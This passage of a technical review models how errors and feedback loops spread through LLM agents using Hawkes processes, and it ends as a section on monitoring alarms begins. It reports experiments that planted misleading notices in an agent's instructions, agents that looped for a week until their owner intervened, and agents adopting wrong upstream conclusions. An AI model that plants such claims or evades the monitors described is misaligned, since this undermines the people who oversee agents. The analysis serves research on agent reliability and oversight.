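Sinha, Arun and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a simple task. The model received a list of words, each with a number. At every turn it saw one of the words and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that previous total was wrong.

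The models became less accurate as the share of planted errors in their history rose. Even very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 with a fully correct history, got worse. The task and the number of turns stayed the same, so neither difficulty nor length can explain the decline.

By contrast, when Qwen3 models could think before answering, their accuracy stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains these models to give the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The software also removes the models' earlier reasoning from the history, which may be another reason. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers. A model can compute a sum without using its earlier answers, but a coding agent can't ignore the files it has already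 changed, so the result may not carry over to the agents in AgentLogs.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In ordinary runs, the model Qwen3-8B completed 40.1 percent of tasks when it made no invalid moves, and 6.7 percent when failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40 percent of the history. The researchers then stopped runs partway through and continued copies of each one from the same state, with the same number of remaining moves. They inserted failed actions that had changed nothing in the simulated house into some copies, and neutral text of the same length into others. The table shows the change in the success rate, in percentage points, for insertions a quarter of the way through.

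| Number of insertions | Failed actions | Neutral text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| Two | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| Three | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |

Halfway through, the differences were 2.0, 3.0 and 2.9 points. Three repeats of the earlier insertions gave nearly the same results, so the effect is unlikely to be chance. But it is small next to the 33-point gap in ordinary runs, and much of the harm came from the added length alone. The effect and the gap are not strictly comparable, because the worst ordinary runs contained many more failures, and real failures also use up moves. Still, a model of ordinary runs that attributed the whole gap to errors triggering errors would greatly overstate that effect.

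The last column also fits poorly with a Hawkes process, in which the effects of separate errors add up. Three planted failures did no more harm than one, when they should have done about three times as much. This only hints that additivity fails, because the outcome here is success on the whole task rather than the rate of later errors.

### When is a repeated error a new one?

The way researchers score errors can make one error seem to cause the next. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave models chains of tool calls in which each call used the previous call's result. In chains of six, Llama 3.1 8B got 57 percent of calls right when the researchers supplied a correct history, but only 18 percent when it worked from its own. However, after one wrong result, no later value could match the answer key, even if the model did everything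 else correctly.

Noorain and colleagues therefore rescored each call by whether it was right given the value the model actually had. Under this scoring, earlier errors reduced accuracy by 15 percent for Llama and 32 percent for another small model, with wide intervals that exclude zero. A larger model that reasoned explicitly, qwen3.6-27b, made no errors in 298 calls, so it had none to propagate.

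*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that an error in a model's history can persist through later steps. A version of Qwen3-8B without reasoning had to number each record it processed, and it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by ten when Serval checked, up to 20 steps later. When each new message included a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

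Serval's model looks extremely self-exciting if every wrong number counts as a new error, and not self-exciting at all if only the first one counts. Yan and colleagues count every new statement of a false claim, including a repeat, unless it belongs to the same decision. An agent that wrongly says three times that a project lacks an npm set-up therefore produces three state errors. A supervisor may want to count repeats because they show that the agent is still wrong, but they inflate any estimate of how often one mistake leads to a different one.

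### Errors outside the text

Planting errors in a model's text reproduces only part of a real error's effect. A real error may also delete a file or book the wrong venue, and that damage remains even if someone edits the history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the two parts separately. They took 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value and let either gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5 continue. The model got 66 percent of the remaining entries right after a truthful note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51 percent after an uninformative note. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value lowered the share from 50 to 44 percent.

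So these newer models still depend on what their history contains, and a history without visible errors can be worse than one with them. The experiments on text alone may also understate the effect of real errors, because they leave out the damage those errors do.

Visible errors can also help an agent correct itself. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. The paper also reports that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type. Agents may learn from the first recovery, but this comparison has the same weakness as the others, because an agent that recovers once may have an easier task.

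Agents recover from some errors, which suggests that errors differ in how long their effects last. An error that the agent fixes within three steps may have no further effect, while one it never notices can mislead it until the session ends. A kernel fitted to all errors averages over both kinds.

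## Can a branching matrix reveal feedback loops between agents?

A feedback loop occurs when an agent's actions trigger actions by other agents that lead back to the first agent. In principle, a branching matrix can reveal such loops. If each agent has one event type, a loop between two agents appears as two positive entries on opposite sides of the diagonal, and the largest eigenvalue shows whether the activity dies out. But there appears to be no published multivariate Hawkes fit to the logs of deployed agents that interact. The nearest evidence comes from planted errors, simulated groups of agents, and reply threads on Moltbook.

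### Two agents that trigger each other

Suppose agents A and B work on the same project and can message each other. Each action triggers an average of 0.2 further actions by the same agent and 0.7 by the other, so

G = [[0.2, 0.7], [0.7, 0.2]].

The eigenvalues are 0.9 and −0.5, so the system is stable. But one spontaneous action by A leads to ten actions in total, counting itself, with about 5.3 by A and 4.7 by B. If each agent takes one spontaneous action per minute, each acts ten times a minute in total.

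If the 0.7 rises to 0.85, the largest eigenvalue becomes 1.05 and the activity no longer settles. How fast the activity grows also depends on how quickly the agents respond, which the matrix doesn't show. At 5 percent growth per generation, activity doubles about every 14 generations. That takes a little over a minute if every response takes five seconds, and seven hours if every response takes half an hour.

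Testing the agents separately would not reveal any of this, because each spontaneous action by either agent alone leads to only 1.25 actions.

A's log is also misleading when both agents are running. Of A's ten actions per minute, one is spontaneous, two follow A's own actions and seven follow B's. An analyst who treats B's messages as outside requests will conclude that A is mildly self-exciting and receives many requests, and B's log will look the same. If the analyst ignores B's messages, the round trips through B will look like self-excitation by A. The variance-to-mean estimator would then give a branching ratio of about 0.86, which is high enough to cause concern, but the analyst would look for the fault in A.

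Pooling the two logs gives the right ratio, 0.9. But it would give the same ratio if the agents ignored each other and each action triggered an average of 0.9 further actions by the same agent. The matrix distinguishes the two cases. Blocking messages between the agents would cut each one's activity from 10 actions per minute to 1.25 if they are in a loop, and would change nothing if they ignore each other. Blocking messages at random times would also show whether an apparent loop is real or comes from a common cause, such as a user who often writes to both agents at once.

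Some real loops don't grow. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two agents that someone had asked to relay each other's messages. They kept replying for more than a week, until their owner intervened. If every message triggers exactly one reply, both off-diagonal entries are 1, and so is the largest eigenvalue. A Hawkes family with that eigenvalue eventually dies out, but agents that always reply once never stop. Their message rate stays constant, so an alarm for bursts could miss them.

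Other loops are visible in the code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and flagged 74 potential endless loops, without using event times. One program kept asking a language model for a plan until it could parse the answer, with no limit on attempts.

### Loops and one-way chains

A large entry in the matrix is not enough to make a loop. Suppose each action by A triggers five by B, but B never triggers A. The largest eigenvalue is then the larger of the two agents' self-excitation entries. With more agents, it is still the largest self-excitation entry if work only passes forward. Such a workflow can produce a lot of activity, but an agent's actions can't trigger more of its own actions through other agents.

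Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, built a model of error propagation on this structure. They ran each task twice, with and without a planted disturbance, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. From these pairs they estimated how strongly each agent passes on four kinds of error, such as factual mistakes and irrelevant content. They then combined the agents' matrices along the workflow. If the agents exchange messages for several rounds, the model treats each round as a new set of agents, which turns the loop into a chain. The total effect is a finite sum,

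I + W + W² + … + W^L,

where W contains the effects of each agent's output on the next agent's output and L is the length of the longest path. For a Hawkes process, the sum is infinite.

The distinction matters for loops with a limit on the number of rounds. In the two-agent example, one spontaneous action and its first three generations of descendants total 3.4 actions on average if the eigenvalue is 0.9 (stable), and 4.3 if it is 1.05 (unstable). Over so short a time, the two systems differ by less than one action on average.

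Yu and colleagues tested their model on six workflows, three Qwen language models and ten sets of questions. Its predictions of how strongly an error would affect the final output had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. This is good evidence that one can measure influence agent by agent and combine the results into a prediction for the whole system. But they planted the disturbances themselves and knew which agents read whose messages. An analyst with only the event times from a deployed system would have to infer those links.

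### An infection model and its threshold

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim as an infection. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. In each round, an agent drops the claim with probability δ, and an agent that relies on it passes it to each of its readers with probability β. This gives

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − Π_j (1 − βa_ij s_j(t))],

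where a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 otherwise. The product is the probability that no other agent passes on the claim. While few agents hold it, products of two small probabilities are negligible, which leaves

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t).

If ρ is the largest eigenvalue of A, the fastest-growing pattern is multiplied by 1 − δ + βρ each round. The claim therefore spreads at first if βρ > δ.

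This is the Hawkes threshold in another form. An agent keeps the claim for 1/δ rounds on average and, early on, infects β agents per link per round. The matrix of direct infections is therefore (β/δ)A. Its largest eigenvalue, βρ/δ, is the branching ratio, and the claim spreads if this is above 1. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) applies the same idea to faults that spread through software maintained by coding agents. Its branching ratio is qκ, where q reflects how readily faults pass along a connection and κ is the average number of onward connections. When κ is 5, the threshold is q = 0.2.

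Once a claim has spread, the infection model levels off because an agent that already holds the claim can't adopt it again, while a Hawkes process with a branching ratio above 1 keeps growing. The table shows the values Xie and colleagues fitted for four ways of connecting agents.

| Layout | β | δ | Final share of agents with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one central agent | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
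| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

These values make the branching ratio hard to use because β/δ is almost 15 per link for the mesh and infinite for the star. When δ is close to zero, Xie and colleagues recommend checking whether βρ exceeds δ instead of calculating the ratio.

A more basic limitation is that the eigenvalue ρ only shows whether a process can sustain itself, and a single pass through a chain can do all the damage without a loop. If messages in the chain only travel forward, ρ is zero and the criterion predicts no growth, yet 92 percent of the agents ended up with the claim.

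Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of the agent that starts the work, to see how far the error would spread. In five of six common software frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even though some of the systems included reviewers. In the two star-shaped systems, a claim planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 16 percent of agents in one system and 10 percent in the other.

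But agents are supposed to trust their instructions, and this notice was plausible. When the researchers inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, in most settings it reached the final result in fewer than 12 percent of runs. The transmission probability β therefore depends heavily on the claim and its source, so a value fitted to one planted error is a poor guide to how another will spread.

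### Errors that fade

Ordinary errors can shrink as they pass from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 short chains of language models on questions from ten fields. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. In chains of three, the average score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.64 overall, or about 0.80 per hand-off.

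The 0.80 score mixes old errors with new ones added by later agents, so it isn't a matrix entry, even though it is below 1. Factual accuracy also fell from 0.789 to 0.769, so some of the apparent improvement may come from agents dropping or softening claims instead of correcting them.

The agents could judge many of the answers from general knowledge but had little reason to doubt the planted notice, which is a likely reason these errors faded and the notice did not. But agents that can check an answer do not always correct it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studied single hand-offs in which the receiving agent had enough evidence to correct a wrong answer. The receiver sometimes cited the correct evidence in its reasoning and still adopted the other agent's conclusion.

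### Are groups of agents close to critical?

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in simulated groups of 8 to 512 agents. The agents solved coding, planning and reasoning tasks by delegating work and by revising, contradicting or merging one another's claims. Every claim was linked to the claims it built on, so each cascade could be traced back to its root. Most cascades were small, but the largest contained 1,320 events. Cascade sizes followed a power law, except that very large cascades were rarer than a pure power law would predict.

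Venkatesh and Cui explain this with a branching process in which each claim leads to λ new claims on average. They argue that λ is close to 1 and that limits on agents, text length and computing budgets stop the largest cascades.

The cascade sizes alone are weak evidence for this. In the simplest critical branching process, cascade sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, whereas the estimate here was 2.2. The theory also assumes that agents prefer claims that have already attracted activity, which can produce very large cascades even when λ is not close to 1. Counting how many new claims each claim led to would be a more direct test, and the recorded links make this possible. The largest cascades grew with group size, but this is also hard to interpret because larger groups received larger workloads.

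In *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2027) used 22 experiments to look for critical behaviour in single agents on long tasks. They compared the task state implied by an agent's actions with the true state, and called each unbroken run of large errors an avalanche. In simulated customer-service work, errors clustered more than independent errors would. But a simple model in which an agent tends to stay right or stay wrong explained part of this clustering, with no need for one error to trigger another.

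Artificially added stress predicted collapse with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stress that arose naturally predicted later failure with a score of only 0.62, about the same as task difficulty. Song and Cai conclude that the evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime, although the paper's subtitle refers to "self-organized criticality". A long run of errors is therefore not enough to show that a branching ratio is near 1, in a single agent or in a group.

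### Counting replies on Moltbook

Moltbook provides better data on agents interacting outside the laboratory. Each comment is linked to the post or comment it answers, so one can count direct replies without fitting a Hawkes model. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) does this for 223,317 comments from the site's first week. In threads with at least one comment, posts received an average of 5.57 direct comments. Those comments received an average of 0.153 replies each, and those replies received an average of 0.008.

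If posts and comments are the two event types, the only large entry is from posts to comments. That entry can't create a feedback loop, because comments in a thread don't create posts. The largest eigenvalue is the average number of replies per comment, about 0.13, far below 1. Back-and-forth exchanges were also rare. Of the 162,430 cases in which one agent replied to another within a thread, the second replied to the first in only 1 percent.

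Replies were fast when they came at all, with a median delay of 4.55 seconds. As a secondary measure, Eziz fitted an exponential kernel to the delays, but the fitted median was about 40 seconds. Eziz does not claim that a Hawkes process generated the data.

The pattern lasted beyond the first week. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed eight months of Moltbook activity with 19.6 million comments. The depth of a discussion grew roughly as the 0.1 power of its size, compared with the 0.5 power in a critical branching process. A discussion ten times as large was therefore about 1.3 times as deep, rather than the 3.2 times expected in a critical process. The depth analysis left out discussions with 100 or more comments, which made up 0.5 percent of posts but contained about 62 percent of comments. A runaway exchange would probably be among the excluded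 discussions.

Reply links also miss the influence of one post on another when an agent reads the first and then writes the second elsewhere. An analyst could look for such effects by fitting a Hawkes process to the event times, and *MoltGraph* (2026), a time-stamped dataset built to detect coordinated agents, is a possible source of data. But a matrix with one event type for each of the roughly 185,000 active agents would have about 34 billion entries, far more than the number of comments, so the analyst would have to group the agents or study a few at a time.

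De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. Agents with the same owner may share a script, which is another common cause that a fitted matrix could show as a feedback loop. Grouping agents by owner would help with this problem.

### Hawkes processes that schedule agents

Several researchers have used Hawkes processes to run simulated agents, which is easier than detecting loops between real ones. In *HawkesLLM*, Deng, Ye and Xie (2026) fitted a multivariate process to 248 news headlines about the Artemis II moon mission, sorted into five types of outlet. A language model then wrote new headlines in the style of each type. The fitted process determined when the next headline appeared and which type of outlet it came from. It also selected up to three types with the strongest current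 influence on that outlet type and gave the model the latest headline from each.

The generated headlines had an average similarity score of 0.64 with real headlines from the same period, compared with 0.62 for headlines written from randomly chosen predecessors. The gap was wider near the end of the simulations, at 0.68 against 0.59. But the test covered only 62 generated headlines, and the same family of language models wrote and scored them. The work shows that a fitted matrix can be used to choose what agents read, but not that it can reveal a feedback loop in their logs, because the events came from human news outlets.

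Other simulators use Hawkes processes with no links between agents. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) used one to decide when simulated email users became active and found that self-excitation alone worked well enough. Zhang and colleagues likewise used separate parameters for each volunteer in their Shenzhen simulation.

The fitting procedure in *HawkesLLM* also shows why detection is harder than simulation. The best-fitting exponential kernel gave a largest eigenvalue of 1.05, so Deng and colleagues rejected that fit as unstable and used fits with largest eigenvalues of 0.87 and 0.85. The constant baseline may have inflated the 1.05, as in the S&P dispute. Rejecting unstable fits is sensible for a simulator, but a monitoring system that did so would discard the runaway loops it is supposed to find.

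## Which assumptions of the market model fail for agent logs?

Order-book models rely on five assumptions that fail for agent logs: many traders act at once, one precise clock times every event, data are plentiful, conditions are fairly stable, and event types have a fixed meaning. Unstable conditions are the most serious problem because they can look just like self-excitation. However, agent logs have two advantages over public market data. They often record which call led to which, and an analyst can sometimes rerun an agent with one event removed.

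### A single agent waits

One trader can send an order just after another trader has. In the Eurex data, Rambaldi and colleagues never saw two events within about 10 microseconds of each other, possibly because of processing delays. The average gap between DAX events is thousands of times longer, so a model can ignore this limit. By contrast, a single agent usually calls a tool, waits for the result and spends several seconds writing before it acts again, so each action makes another one less likely for a while.

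A Hawkes process with non-negative kernels cannot model evenly spaced events. Each past event adds zero or more to the intensity, so the intensity never drops below the baseline and another event can always follow immediately. The closest such a model can get to an evenly spaced stream is a Poisson process, where the kernel is zero. Suppose the gaps between an agent's events are independent, with a standard deviation of half their mean. Over long windows, the variance of the event count is then a quarter of its mean, and the variance-to-mean formula gives a branching ratio of 1 − √4 = −1. This is impossible with non-negative kernels, because the branching ratio is the average number of events that each event directly triggers.

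The nonlinear version of the model allows negative kernels and puts a floor under the whole sum:

λ_i(t) = max(0, μ_i + Σ_j Σ_s φ_ij(t − s)).

Laub and colleagues simulate the one-type case with μ = 0.5 and φ(t) = −e^(−2t), the earlier exponential example with its sign reversed. An event after a long silence lowers the sum to −0.5, so the intensity drops to zero, stays there for 0.35 seconds, then climbs back towards 0.5. The events are more evenly spaced than in a Poisson process.

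Fitting the nonlinear model is harder, because the likelihood requires the total intensity over each gap, and therefore the moment at which the intensity leaves zero. Many methods skip this step and ignore the floor, which works if the intensity rarely reaches zero. For a waiting agent it is at zero much of the time. Bonnet, Martinez Herrera and Sangnier (2022), in *Inference of multivariate exponential Hawkes processes with inhibition*, solved the problem for exponential kernels by assuming that all influences on type i decay at the same rate β_i. If the sum just after an event is a negative number x, and no other event follows, the intensity restarts after

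(1/β_i) log((μ_i − x)/μ_i).

With x = −0.5, μ = 0.5 and β = 2, this gives the 0.35 seconds above. The method detected both excitation and inhibition in recordings of neurons.

Neurons also resemble agents in that their kernels may be negative at first and positive later, because a neuron cannot fire again for a short time after firing. A single exponential cannot fit this shape because it never changes sign. In *Nonparametric estimation of Hawkes processes with RKHSs*, Bonnet and Sangnier (2024) estimate such kernels without assuming a formula for them.

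With signed kernels, events can no longer be treated as parents and children, so the entries of the branching matrix are no longer average numbers of children. A kernel also has the same shape after every event of its type, but one tool call may take a fraction of a second and another 20 minutes. Since the log records when each result arrived, setting the agent's intensity to zero while a call is open works better than using signed kernels. The remaining time between actions is mostly the time the model takes to write, which is little help in detecting errors or loops. For a single agent, predicting the type of the next action is often more useful than predicting its time.

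One agent's waits matter less when many agents share a stream. If 200 agents work independently, a wait by one of them hardly affects the total event rate, much as one trader's pause hardly affects an order book.

### Whose clock?

Eurex time-stamps its own events to the microsecond, and fewer than 0.2 percent of the events that Rambaldi and colleagues used were simultaneous. The older S&P data contained bundled updates, but these were only a measurement error. An agent's log can mix several processes that run at different speeds even if its time stamps are perfect.

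In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) had to model several delays separately to give artificial conversations realistic time stamps. They sampled the user's reading and writing speeds and the model's generation speed, and allowed about one second per tool call. A change in any of these speeds changes the spacing of events, even if the agent makes the same decisions.

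A uniform change in speed does not alter the branching ratio, which is the number of children per event. If everything runs twice as fast, the baseline and the decay rate both double. But a faster model does not make the user type faster, so in practice only some of the gaps between events shrink.

A more fundamental problem is that a kernel measured in minutes fades during a pause, while an error in the agent's text remains. A language model receives no information about elapsed time unless the software adds it. Cheng and colleagues tested whether models knew when to look something up again instead of relying on an earlier result. Without time stamps, the models did about as well as random guessing (50 percent). With time stamps, no model scored above 65 percent. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

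A long pause can raise the risk of an error. For example, an agent may reuse a share price that it checked an hour ago and that has since changed. A decaying kernel predicts that the risk falls during the pause. To fix this, the kernel can measure time in decisions, so that it doesn't decay during a pause, while the baseline includes the real time since the agent last checked its information.

### A thousand coefficients

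A model with ten event types has 100 kernels. If the analyst estimates each kernel in ten time bins, the model has 1,000 coefficients plus ten baseline rates. Exponential kernels need fewer parameters because each has only a height and a decay rate. Filimonov and Sornette count 210 parameters for ten types, and they mention a published ten-type model that used restrictions to reduce the number to 32.

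Markets produce enough data to fit very large models. Rambaldi and colleagues used about 160 points per kernel, so they had to estimate some 92,000 values for their 576 kernels. A year of DAX trading has about 110 million events, or more than a thousand per value. An average coding session in TraceLab has about 100 tool calls, or one for every ten coefficients in the ten-type model.

Pooling all of TraceLab's sessions gives more than 400 calls per coefficient, but this average is misleading because three tools account for most of Claude's calls, and two rare types may almost never occur close together. Errors are rarer still. If the 161 errors that Yan and colleagues found on GitHub belonged to ten types, the branching matrix would have 100 entries, with 1.6 errors per entry. In the simulations by Raza and Smith, one event per entry gave an estimation error of 63 percent.

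Pooling also assumes that all sessions share one set of kernels and that the baseline captures differences between them, including task difficulty. A safer way to reduce the data needed is to use fewer event types and give all kernels the same shape, so that only their sizes vary. Many recent methods also look for a sparse matrix, in which most entries are zero. For agent logs, an analyst who knows which agents can read each other's messages and files can set many entries to zero in advance.

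### Phases that look like self-excitation

On the DAX, the branching matrix stayed almost constant during the day while the baseline rates rose and fell. An agent may spend an hour reading files one at a time and then run a series of quick tests. Its owner may also rewrite the prompt or switch models, which could change the kernels as well as the baseline. Both traders and agents may behave differently once someone monitors them.

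Suppose an agent alternates between long slow phases, with one event per minute, and equally long fast phases, with nine per minute. Within a phase, events follow a Poisson process. A ten-minute window contains 10 events on average in a slow phase and 90 in a fast one, so the counts have a mean of 50 and a variance of 50 + 40² = 1,650. The variance-to-mean formula from Hardiman and Bouchaud then gives a branching ratio of 0.83, although the true value is zero.

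| Window | Mean count | Variance | False branching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 21 | 0.51 |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 1,650 | 0.83 |
| 30 minutes | 150 | 14,550 | 0.90 |

The estimate keeps rising as long as the windows are much shorter than the phases. A power-law kernel with a ratio near 1 produces a similar rise, so the rise alone does not show which of the two caused it.

The natural alternative to a Hawkes process here is the regime-switching Poisson process, also called a Markov-modulated Poisson process. A hidden state switches at random between a few values, each with its own constant event rate, and events affect neither the state nor one another. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (Katageri, Rani and Sengupta, 2026) uses a two-state version to generate artificial language-model requests for testing scheduling methods, with 50 requests per second in one state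 and 120 in the other. The paper also cites production records with distinct periods of high and low demand, but it does not fit the process to an agent's log.

Hidden phases, like differences in task difficulty, can produce data that looks like a Hawkes process, because each event makes the fast phase more likely. In the example above, one event raises the probability of the fast phase to 0.9, which raises the expected rate from 5 per minute to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. The rate falls again while no events occur.

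In the hidden-phase model, a second event immediately after the first raises the expected rate only from 8.2 to 8.9, and the rate can never exceed 9. In a linear Hawkes process, the second event would add as much as the first. An analyst can therefore fit both models and compare their log likelihoods on held-out sessions. Yan and colleagues compared their model with a baseline that had no hidden phases, so their gain does not rule out the hidden-phase model.

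A stream can also have both phases and triggering. *Markov-Modulated Hawkes Processes for Sporadic and Bursty Event Occurrences* (Wu, Ward and colleagues, 2019) combines the two in a model where events are Poisson in the inactive state and excite one another in the active state. The data were emails from one university user to another over 122 days, with bursts, long silences and isolated messages. The combined model described these emails better than a switching Poisson model, which failed to separate the different kinds of activity, or a plain Hawkes process, which cannot easily produce the silences. *Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data* (2013) similarly combines triggering with a baseline that fluctuates at random, and finds that both contagion and outside fluctuations contribute to clusters of crime.

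Market researchers usually let the baseline vary smoothly instead. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) found that the baseline had to follow changes over a few tens of minutes to avoid overestimating the branching ratio. Sudden jumps are harder to model. In simulations from *Detection of intensity bursts using Hawkes processes* (2016), omitting a single burst from the model could raise the estimated branching ratio to 1 when the true value was 0.3. A coding agent can change phase within minutes, and a baseline flexible enough to follow these changes may also account for events that earlier events actually triggered.

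The branching ratio may change temporarily, for example when an agent gets stuck in a loop. In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) simulated streams with a ratio of 0.65 that rose to 1.35 for a short episode. A model that assumed a constant ratio gave a median estimate of 0.96, which hides the episode when activity was growing out of control. Sornette's method uses the data to distinguish a temporary rise in the branching ratio from one in the baseline. When only the baseline had risen, the method wrongly detected an episode of self-excitation less than 1 percent of the time.

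That figure assumes a fairly accurate value for how long an event's influence lasts. If the value is wrong, an analyst can mistake an outside surge for self-excitation. This is a particular risk for agents because their response times depend on the tool and the model. Agent logs have one advantage over market data, which is that they often record the model, the prompt and the tools in use. An analyst can include these in the baseline directly and use hidden states only for the variation they don't explain.

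### What counts as the same event?

An exchange accepts a short list of order types, and two cancellations differ only in a few numbers. Order size also matters, but it is a single number that Rambaldi and colleagues could divide into groups. An agent's shell command may list files or delete them, and only the text of the command distinguishes the two. The same command can also be harmless in a test folder and disastrous in a live database.

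Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and concluded that records with the same structure do not necessarily have the same meaning. Fixed rules for converting logs to a common format must be updated whenever a new source uses different conventions. One system in the review instead uses a language model to convert events as they arrive. This handles unfamiliar formats better, but in a prototype it succeeded less often as the events became more varied. Higher-level labels are also unstable, because two people or models may divide and name the same stretch of a log differently.

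Labelling errors change the estimated kernels. If the true branching ratio is 0.5 and a classifier misses half of the events at random, the ratio of variance to mean falls from 4 to 2.5, and the estimated branching ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.37. Errors that are not random can raise the estimate instead. If a language model labels a whole transcript and becomes stricter after finding one mistake, its labels will cluster even when the mistakes do not.

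The labeller still needs the earlier text, because judging a claim about a file requires knowing what the file contains. But it can judge each event without seeing the labels of the others. Comparing a sample of its labels with careful human labels would then show how many events it misses, and whether it misses fewer after an error.

### Recorded parents

Public market data rarely show which event prompted another, but agent software often records such links. Wang and colleagues describe several logging systems built on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what programs do. OpenTelemetry records each operation as a span, which can include the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. For example, the span for a tool call can identify the agent run that made the call.

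Where the parents are known, an analyst can estimate the branching matrix by counting:

G_ij = (type-i events whose parent is of type j) / (type-j events).

If 200 failed reads have 30 retries as recorded children, the entry is 30/200 = 0.15, which the analyst can calculate without a kernel. The analyst can also use the recorded parents to test a Hawkes model. This means fitting the model to the times alone, calculating its probabilities for each event's parent, and checking how often the most probable parent is the recorded one. Researchers can't run this check on public order data because it doesn't record parents.

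A parent in a trace is the operation that made the call, which may not be what prompted it. All the calls in one request may have the same parent span, even if the third call was a response to an error in the second. *CausalFlow* (2026) logs finer links, for example from a reasoning step to the tool results it refers to, but it still treats each step as potentially dependent on all earlier ones, because the model receives the whole history as input before it acts. An agent's action may therefore have many parents, which would violate the Hawkes assumption that each event has at most one.

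Wang and colleagues found that logging systems capture activity within an agent well but record links between agents less consistently. Those links would be the most useful part of the records for finding feedback loops. Attaching an identifier to each message, and copying it into the record of whatever the recipient does next, would recover some of the missing links.

### Running it again

It is sometimes possible to rerun an agent's work with one action removed, whereas nobody can rerun a day of DAX trading with one order removed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock.

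1. Repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen step, and check that every tool result is identical to the original.
2. Replace the agent's next action with a different one, and let the same agent continue on its own five times.
3. Do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo.
4. Subtract the placebo's success rate from that of the replacement.

The placebo is needed because agents are partly random, so a failed run may succeed on a second attempt without help. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failed runs that seldom succeeded when retried, with an average success rate of 3.5 percent. They then asked 13 language models to choose one step in each run and a better action for it. The best model's choices raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. A single action can therefore decide a run's outcome, even though the runs average 66 steps. But Canale and Soulis point out that an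 action that rescues a run doesn't necessarily correct the original mistake.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, draws a new action from the same agent at one step and lets the run continue. This also redraws every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem important because the agent gets another chance at the decisive one. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new draw still changes the outcome. The method can also divide responsibility between steps that cause a failure only in combination, an interaction that a linear Hawkes process cannot represent. In a synthetic test with two such steps, it correctly gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45.

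These studies measure success or failure, but the same design could test a branching ratio. If an error has a branching ratio of 0.5, removing it should also prevent one later error on average, counting indirect descendants. If the number of later errors has a variance of 16, estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 128 reruns with the original error and 128 without it. An analyst could spread these reruns over many sessions.

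The two versions soon diverge, so they can be compared only by averages over many reruns, not event by event. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options at the first step and reran the agent. At the next step, the agent made the same choice as in the original run in only 28 percent of cases, and the two runs were often on different pages.

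Replay also requires restoring the agent's environment to an earlier state. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, but a real agent may already have sent an email or changed a shared file. It is even harder to recreate how people would have responded. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes a model's earlier replies in a conversation but keeps the user's recorded messages, even though a real user might have responded differently to the changed replies. For now, replay can test whether one error leads to another inside a sandbox, but not how an error spreads through the people who work with the agent.

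## How would a Hawkes alarm work, and how often would it be wrong?

A Hawkes alarm would compare an agent's log with a model of normal activity and go off when the events are too improbable under that model. It could catch a runaway loop or a new link between agents, but not a single harmful action at an ordinary moment. How often it gives false alarms depends heavily on whether the model allows for normal bursts. In the example below, a threshold that ignores these bursts produces about 27 times as many false alarms as intended.

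### Building the alarm

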